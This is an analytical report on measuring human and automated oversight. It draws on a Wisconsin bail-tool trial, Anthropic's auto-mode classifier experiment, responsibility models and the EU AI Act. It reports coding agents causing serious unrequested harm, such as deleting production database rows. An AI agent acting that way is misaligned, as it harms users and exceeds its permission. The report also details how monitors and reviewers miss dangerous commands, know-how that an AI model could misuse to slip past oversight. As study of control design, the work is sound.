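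The tool produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it in only about half, chosen at random. The control group was therefore also a silent run of the tool. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases enrolled. Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method, not the trial's final result.

In a preprint of the same study, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give the number of cases for each combination of recommendation and decision. The percentages below follow from those counts.

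| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the tool's | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing the judge the tool's recommendation increased agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), from about 70% of cases in the hidden group to three-quarters. Without the hidden group, all of that agreement could have been mistaken for the tool's influence. The total amount of cash bail hardly changed because the advice led to more bail in some cases and less in others.

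### Measuring errors when some outcomes are missing

It is harder to tell whether the changed decisions were better. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a release as a mistake if the person then commits a new crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would have committed none on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake, because the person did not get a signature bond. This selective labels problem can also occur in AI oversight, since a reviewer who blocks an action may never learn what it would have done.

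Randomisation offers a way round it. The share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of them gets either a signature bond, which is correct and observable, or cash bail, which is unnecessary and unobservable. If correct releases rise, unnecessary bail must therefore fall by the same amount:

change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases).

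For example, suppose each group had 1,000 cases. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 560 people who commit no crime and 190 who do. With it, the judge releases 580 and 180. Wrong releases fall by 10 and unnecessary bail decisions by 20, so the judge makes 30 fewer mistakes. We can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of unnecessary bail decisions in each group.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. Each case must have a chance of being assigned to either condition, which the trial's design guarantees. The recommendation must affect the outcome only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge told people their scores and this changed their behaviour. Recommendations shown in earlier cases must also not affect the judge's decisions in later ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible, but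 a judge who saw recommendations in half the cases might still learn the tool's logic and apply it in the rest, which would make the measured effect too small.

They found no significant change in the overall error rate, wrong releases or unnecessary bail. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison of two groups this size has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for the overall error rate, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible. They also didn't estimate how the effect varies between judges.

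The trial had no arm in which the tool decided alone, but its data can still narrow down how the tool would have performed. In the control group, the judge released 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and their outcomes are known. The only disagreements with unknown outcomes involve the 89 people for whom the judge set bail and the tool recommended release. The worst case for the tool is that all 89 would have committed a crime if released, and the best case is that none would have. The full method narrows this range using information from the other group and the characteristics of each case.

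The tool alone would have set more unnecessary bail than the judge. In the control group, the judge set bail for 89 people the tool would have released, and released 195 people for whom the tool would have set bail. Even if all 89 of those bail decisions were unnecessary, the tool would have made more such mistakes as long as more than 89 of the 195 released people committed no crime. Differences in wrong releases were generally not significant. For new crime, the judge was clearly better overall only if an unnecessary bail decision counted at least 1.78 times as much as a wrong release. At lower weights the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better at any weight tested. In the preprint, the threshold for new violent crime is 0.35, so the judge did better on that outcome even if both mistakes counted equally.

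The same method can test an AI that was not in the trial, provided it can produce a decision for every case. Llama 3, now an old language model, received the same information as the tool and also set more unnecessary bail than the judge.

The definition of a mistake is limited because it counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have committed a crime if released on a signature bond, even if they would have committed the same crime after paying bail.

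### How the trial fits other evidence on judges

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk tools in criminal courts. They ask separately how well a tool predicts, how it compares with a judge, and how it changes a judge's decisions, and they stress that answering one question does not settle the others. They conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often overrule them.

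The review describes the Wisconsin trial as the first randomised field trial of its kind. A meta-analysis it cites combined 22 observational studies and found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so they give little reason to doubt the trial's finding of no clear effect.

Comparisons between judges and algorithms depend on the algorithm. One study in the review simulated bail decisions by a machine-learning model and found potential reductions of up to 24.7% in crime and up to 41.9% in jailing. The Wisconsin tool, a much simpler scoring system, set more unnecessary bail than the judge. A better tool might help judges more, but only if they changed the right decisions in response.

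Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in this literature that judges rely too much on the tools. They report that judges shown the Wisconsin recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but the preprint's counts give 75.5%. The 70% figure matches the group that never saw the recommendations and so could not have followed them.

### When users choose their own group

In Anthropic's comparison of coding sessions flagged by its safety pipeline, users chose between manual approval and auto mode rather than being randomly assigned. The sessions came from May and June 2026 and from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval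 and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so the gap depends on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Anthropic did not publish the session counts, but hypothetical counts show how the same gap could arise with no difference in harm.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
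| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| All flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Serious harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode lets tasks run longer without interruption, so its sessions may have more chances to set off a false alarm. If the pipeline instead flagged fewer harmless sessions in auto mode, the real gap would be larger than the published one.

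Users' choice of mode could also produce part of the gap. Auto mode was not yet the default, and developers working on live systems may have kept manual approval because the same mistake does more damage there than in a test project. Users' choices could also make manual approval look safer, if the most careful developers preferred it. Anthropic reports no adjustment for the type of work or user. If the grading model tended to miss the same harms as the auto mode classifier, it would also undercount the harm the classifier let through.

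Auto mode may really be safer, and Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids the selection problem because people and the classifier judged the same commands. But the session data can't show how much safer it is in ordinary use. A company could measure this by changing each account's default at a randomly chosen time. It would then compare all accounts by their assigned default, including those whose users switched back, and grade a random sample of sessions, flagged or not, without telling the grader which mode was in use.

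### How many reviewers and how many items

A study's result can vary with the items and reviewers it happens to include. The FDA recommends confidence intervals that account for variation in both. It notes that having every reader judge every case gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

A simplified formula shows why the number of reviewers matters so much. Suppose *R* reviewers each judge *I* harmful items with and without flags. Let *A* be the variance of the flags' effect between reviewers, *B* its variance between items, and *E* the remaining variance. The variance of the estimated average effect is then

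*A* ÷ *R* + *B* ÷ *I* + *E* ÷ (*R* × *I*).

Adding items shrinks the last two terms but not the first. In this invented example, the standard deviations are 10 percentage points between reviewers, 20 between items and 50 for the remaining variation.

| Reviewers | Harmful items | Judgements per arm | Margin of error for the change in catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | ±12 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | ±10 points |
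| 16 | 25 | 400 | ±10 points |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | ±7 points |

With four reviewers, using ten times as many items barely narrows the margins, and the true margins are wider than calculated because the normal approximation is too optimistic for such a small group. Many AI companies may not have 16 suitable reviewers. If a company only wants to know how flags affect its current team, it can leave out the first term. More items will then help a lot, but the result would not apply to reviewers hired later.

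### What a device regulator asks for

For software that marks medical images, the FDA recommends testing the device without a clinician when it is new or when a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The test data should be kept apart from the data used in development. Developers should report results for different kinds of abnormality and at each threshold the device offers. When they compare a new version with an old one, they should also check how much the marks overlap, because two versions with similar error rates can mark different things and so affect clinicians differently.

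A reader study then compares clinicians' performance with and without the device. For some types of image software, US regulations require evidence that the software improves readers' performance, but the detailed study designs are only recommendations. The clinicians who establish the correct answers should not be among the readers. Developers may add cases of disease, although the FDA warns that this can change how readers behave.

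These rules would need some changes for AI oversight. The usual comparison is with unaided clinicians, so a device can pass by helping them even if it would do better without them. The guidance also excludes triage software, so it covers advisers but not the gates that AI companies mostly use.

The FDA may also accept an updated device without a new reader study if its standalone sensitivity has improved and its false positives have not increased. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that clinicians will use the new version at least as well as the old one. If clinicians became less attentive and this cancelled the improvement, a standalone test would not detect it.

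### What a study should report

| What to report | What it lets others check |
|---|---|
| Catch and false alarm rates for the monitor alone, reviewers alone and both together | Whether each part adds anything to the other |
| Reviewers' errors with and without flags, split by whether the monitor was right | Whether flags caused the errors or the items were hard |
| How items entered the study, how many were harmful and how many the monitor never flagged | Whether selection could explain the result |
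| Who set the labels and what they could see | Whether the labels favour one arm |
| What was random, and when reviewers saw the flags | Whether the arms are comparable and match normal work |
| Numbers of reviewers and items, with intervals that allow for both | Whether the result is likely to hold for other people and items |

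## Dividing credit and failure between monitor and reviewer

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is useful for dividing credit because a person and a monitor separately judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published it in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on most of its Claude Code plans. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks a coding agent's commands in place of the user. For the experiment, a research vendor recruited professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. As they worked, the agent asked them for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the request did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study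 was measuring.

They blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to approve requests from the start. Randomly assigning the position of the dangerous command would have ruled out the second explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report doing so.

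The gap between the person and the classifier is far too large to be due to chance, but it may differ in ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which could have made them careless, though knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product that did well in it. The comparison included no harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Overblocking probably doesn't explain the classifier's score, since it mistakenly blocked only 0.4% of real tool calls in Anthropic's March tests, but the experiment itself gives no false alarm rate for the person or the classifier.

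Testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed about 100 of the same commands, but they missed 110. A difference this large would occur by chance in less than 1% of such experiments. Neither had access to the other's answers, so the overlap arose because some commands were hard for both, not because one influenced the other.

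### Credit for what the pair stops

Suppose that either the person or the classifier can block a command. Together they block 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. We could credit the person with 13.6 percentage points, which is the share people block by themselves, or with 0.6 points, which is what they add to the classifier. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the classifier would also have blocked 137 of the 143 commands that people blocked.

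The Shapley value, a method from the theory of cooperative games, settles this by averaging. It takes every order in which the parties could join, records how much each one adds on joining, and averages the results. With two parties there are only two orders. If *v* is the share of dangerous commands stopped, and nobody stops anything when both are absent, then

human's value = ½ × [*v*(human) + *v*(both) − *v*(classifier)].

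Here that is ½ × (13.6 + 89.6 − 89.0), or 7.1 points. The same calculation gives the classifier 82.5 points, and the two values add up to the pair's 89.6%.

A gate blocks a command only when the monitor flags it and the reviewer upholds the flag. Used as a gate, the pair would stop only the 137 commands in the top left cell.

| Rule | Pair stops | Human's value | Classifier's value |
|---|---|---|---|
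| Either can block | 89.6% | 7.1 points | 82.5 points |
| Both must agree | 13.0% | −31.2 points | 44.2 points |

The human's value is negative under the second rule because people would release 800 dangerous commands that the classifier had stopped. The people and their answers are the same in both rows, so a Shapley value describes a person's contribution to a particular pipeline, and a company can't use it to score the person's skill. The value also depends on which outcomes are counted. These figures leave out harmless commands, and releasing those is much of a reviewer's job.

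All of these figures assume that people would make the same decisions with the classifier present, which is probably false. Someone who knows a classifier is checking every command may read requests less carefully, and someone who sees it has blocked a command may look harder. In a pipeline where both must agree, people would have to uphold about 85% of the classifier's correct blocks before their value rose above zero. In the experiment, where they didn't see those blocks, they stopped 15% of the same commands.

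Reviewers' value also changes over a session. Suppose the classifier would have missed a constant share of the requests that reviewers block. When either the reviewer or the classifier can block a request, the reviewers' value would then fall from about 9 points early in the session to less than 3 after 50 requests. Part of a reviewer's credit would therefore depend on how many requests someone else chose to send them.

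Auto mode follows neither rule. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Users don't review the commands the classifier allows, so the six that only testers caught would go through. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which makes it harder to undo a correct block with a careless click.

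### What "alone" means

To calculate a Shapley value, a company has to decide what would happen if one party were absent. This was simple in the experiment, because each party had judged every command. It is harder in the running example, where the monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful actions and the reviewer upholds 63 of those flags.

Suppose the monitor could block actions by itself, while the reviewer would see nothing without it. The monitor alone would stop 90 actions and the reviewer alone none, so the monitor's Shapley value is 76.5 actions and the reviewer's is −13.5. Now suppose the monitor can only raise flags, and the reviewer must act on them to stop anything. Neither stops any actions alone, so each gets half of the 63 they stop together, or 31.5. The split would be the same if the monitor caught 70% and the reviewer upheld 90%, so in this case the Shapley value can't show which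 of the two is weaker.

A company that wants to find the weaker part can divide the misses instead, by comparing each part with a perfect one. The pipeline misses 37 harmful actions, including 10 that the monitor never flagged. Suppose the reviewer would have missed 3 of those 10 even if the monitor had flagged them. A perfect monitor alone would have prevented 7 of the 37 misses, and a perfect reviewer alone would have prevented 27. Preventing the remaining 3 would have required both parts to improve. The Shapley calculation splits those 3 equally, so it assigns 8.5 misses to the monitor and 28.5 to the reviewer. If the monitor and reviewer swapped catch rates, it would assign 28.5 to the monitor and 8.5 to the reviewer.

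The pipeline's log would show 10 and 27, because it counts everything that never reached a person as a monitor failure. This reasonably records where each action got through, but it slightly overstates what a better monitor could achieve with the same reviewer.

Anthropic's table gives very different results for misses and for catches.

| Rule | Dangerous commands missed | Assigned to the human | Assigned to the classifier |
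|---|---|---|---|
| Either can block | 110 | 55 | 55 |
| Both must agree | 916 | 855 | 61 |

The top row splits the failures equally, even though the classifier missed 11% of the commands and people missed 86%. Because either can block, a command gets through only when both miss it, so a perfect version of either would have stopped all 110. Credit is split almost twelve to one in the classifier's favor because each party's contribution is measured against having no one in its place, rather than against a perfect version.

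### How much of the decision was the person's

Some researchers measure how far the person determined the outcome, whether or not the outcome was good. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define human responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's outputs are known:

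responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*).

*Z* is the final action, and *Y* is the machine's outputs, which consist of its measurements, conclusions and choices. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The person's responsibility is 0 if the machine's outputs completely determine the final action, and 1 if the action is independent of them.

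In the running example, the pipeline blocks 113 of 100,000 actions, which gives an entropy of 0.0127 bits per action. Unflagged actions all pass, so no uncertainty remains about them once the flags are known. Flagged actions still have a 10% chance of being blocked, which leaves 0.0052 bits when averaged over all actions. The reviewer's responsibility is therefore about 41% (0.0052/0.0127) when the calculation uses only the flag and not the monitor's underlying score.

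The responsibility formula doesn't account for whether a decision was right, so a reviewer who upheld 113 flags at random would also have a responsibility of 41%, despite stopping about 9 harmful actions instead of 63. On Anthropic's dangerous commands, the formula gives people about 7% of the responsibility if either party can block and 96% if both must agree. People can have 96% of the responsibility and a Shapley value of −31.2 points because they would determine almost every outcome in that pipeline, mostly for the worse.

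*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a laboratory test of the model. Sixty students played factory quality inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automatic system's verdict. Defects made up 40% of items, and students lost twice as many points for accepting a defective item as for rejecting a good one. The researchers made the task easy or hard by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, and each student worked with a weak system and a strong one. The model predicted how much responsibility a perfectly rational person would have, and the researchers used the students' decisions to measure how much they took.

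| Person's *d′* | System's *d′* | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The prediction was fairly close except when people with a hard task had a strong system. They took almost four times as much responsibility as they should have, which lowered the *d′* they reached together with the system to 2.0, from the 2.3 they would have had by following the light. More human involvement therefore does not always improve oversight, and a high measured share of responsibility can be a sign that a reviewer trusts their own judgement too much.

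The designer's choice of threshold can also change the reviewer's share of responsibility, even when the reviewer's ability stays the same. For a second experiment with 30 students, Douer and Meyer kept the person's *d′* at 1 and the system's at 2.3 but changed the system's threshold. The person's predicted responsibility was 12% with a threshold that suited their goals, and 73% with one so loose that the system flagged 99.6% of defects and 65% of good items. With the loose threshold, a red light was weak evidence of a defect, so the person had to do most of the sorting.

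### Judging one decision after the event

An average over thousands of decisions doesn't show who was responsible for a particular miss. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two measures for a single event in which the person had the final say. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the decision was.

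They give an example in which 20% of cases are real and an alert system catches 69% of those, with a false alarm rate of 7%. The system raises an alert, which by itself implies a 72% chance that the case is real. But the person's own observation by itself implies a 1% chance. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The person dismisses the alert, and the case turns out to be real.

To find the person's share of the information, Douer and Meyer measure how far the combined estimate lies from what each source implies alone. The distance *D* runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones:

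person's share = *D*(combined, machine only) ÷ [*D*(combined, machine only) + *D*(combined, person only)].

The result is 79%, because the combined estimate is much closer to the person's than to the machine's. The decision to dismiss the alert was also reasonable, since with the example's payoffs it had an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for upholding the alert. A careful person would lose this way about 8% of the time, and a log that recorded only "correct alert, dismissed" would make the loss look like negligence.

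The measure of reasonableness depends on the units of the payoffs, because it divides *e* raised to the expected value of the chosen action by *e* raised to the expected value of the best one. Upholding the alert in the example scores practically 0%, but it would score 20% if every payoff were a tenth as large, even though the choice would be the same. The measure is therefore safer to use for identifying the better action than as a percentage.

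Both measures also require a number for how suspicious the item looked to the reviewer at the time, which nobody has for a long transcript of an agent's work. A company could roughly estimate it by giving the same item, with the same flag and time limit, to several other reviewers who don't know the outcome. If most of them also dismiss it, the first reviewer's mistake was probably reasonable.

### Trusting too much, or trusting at the wrong times

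Reviewers can make poor use of a monitor by following it too often or too rarely, or by following it about as often as they should but on the wrong items. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two sources of loss in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer over their own, so the method requires the person's own answer as well as the final one.

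The scale starts at a baseline, which is the score from always following whichever party is better overall. It ends at a benchmark, which is the best score possible from choosing between the two answers case by case. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the best score available to someone who follows the AI as often as this person does. Discrimination loss is that best score minus the person's actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline.

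Suppose a reviewer and a monitor disagree on 100 items, and the monitor is right on 70 of them. Always following the monitor gives 70 correct answers, and choosing the correct side every time would give 100.

| Reviewer's behaviour on the 100 disagreements | Correct | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the monitor | 70 | 100% | 0% |
| Follows it 70 times, and it is right 60 of those times | 80 | 0% | 67% |
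| Follows it 90 times, and it is right 68 of those times | 76 | 67% | 13% |

The reviewer in the middle row already follows the monitor the right number of times, so telling them to trust it more or to trust it less would not help. They need better ways to recognise its mistakes. A warning about excessive trust might help the reviewer in the bottom row, provided they then overruled the monitor on the items it got wrong.

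Guo and colleagues found a case like the middle row when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this barely lowered their performance. Most of the shortfall came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even choosing perfectly between their own answers and the AI's would barely have improved on the AI alone.

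No reviewer could meet this benchmark when every item is different, because the main version of the calculation then in effect picks the right answer with hindsight. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious version that groups similar items. Even so, discrimination loss doesn't by itself show that a reviewer was careless. If a monitor shows only a yes or no and is equally confident when it is wrong, a reviewer may be unable to tell its good flags from its bad ones, and much of the loss is then due to the monitor's design.

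### Cause and blame

These measures don't establish who deserves blame. Douer and Meyer distinguish a person's role (their assigned duties) from their causal responsibility (what they contributed to the outcome). Moral responsibility and legal liability are separate concepts too. A user who approves each of an agent's commands has the role of preventing harm, but contributes little causally if the classifier already blocks almost everything the user would have blocked.

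Outside observers tend to assign responsibility for a failure by role. *Operator responsibility for outcomes* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2020) applied a model of causal responsibility to a common fault in the control room of a dairy factory. The automation was so much better than the operator at handling the fault that the operator should have complied with it, which made the operator's causal responsibility 0. Managers and other outside observers assigned the operator much more. They may have been thinking of whose job it was, so they weren't necessarily wrong. But a company that disciplined operators on that basis could be punishing them for correctly trusting the automation.

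Students in the factory experiment gave ratings closer to the model. They rated their own contribution lower when the system was strong, and did the same when rating another person in the same position. Having done the task may make it easier to see how little a person can add to a strong system, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

Douer and Meyer use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. The opposite error is to excuse everyone who ignored a warning because the system also raised many false ones. In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trades, and an inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and two other senior managers resigned. Whether ignoring the warning was reasonable depends on how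 often such warnings were true and what else the staff knew, neither of which can be inferred from the loss.

Similarly, each of the 910 testers in Anthropic's experiment who approved a dangerous command made a mistake, but the company that designs the software decides how many requests people see and how much information each one includes. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests, yet they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. This suggests that people push back when the decision is substantial, though they can also reject a plan for reasons other than safety. If nearly everyone in the same position makes the same mistake, replacing one reviewer is unlikely to prevent it from happening again.

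### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates some of the conditions under which reviewers work. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under Article 14(4)(b), they must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system supplies information or recommendations for people's decisions.

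These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as education and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company's internal monitor for coding agents would not obviously fall into either high-risk group.

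Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. Requiring agreement reduces wrong identifications but increases the number of correct ones that people dismiss.

The AI Act explicitly makes the provider responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the organisation using the system controls many of the causes, such as workload and training. The Act separately requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support. The paper argues that this should include making them aware of automation bias as far as the organisation controls its causes, and that a provider shouldn't be able to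 meet its own duty just by giving a notice. It also warns that providers, to make sure they comply, may design systems that encourage overseers to reject too many outputs. Wrong rejections could be costly for the organisations that use the systems and could violate the rights of the people affected.

The Act will be hard to enforce against a particular failure. A single decision rarely proves automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the machine, and for some decisions, such as whether a hiring process was fair, people disagree about the right answer. Re-enacting the review as an experiment would usually cost too much, so according to the paper, courts will probably rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review. Time stamps could show, for example, that a reviewer had only a few seconds for each decision. A company that had regularly withheld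 its monitor's output on a random share of seeded cases would have better evidence, because it could show how often its reviewers made the same mistake without the monitor.
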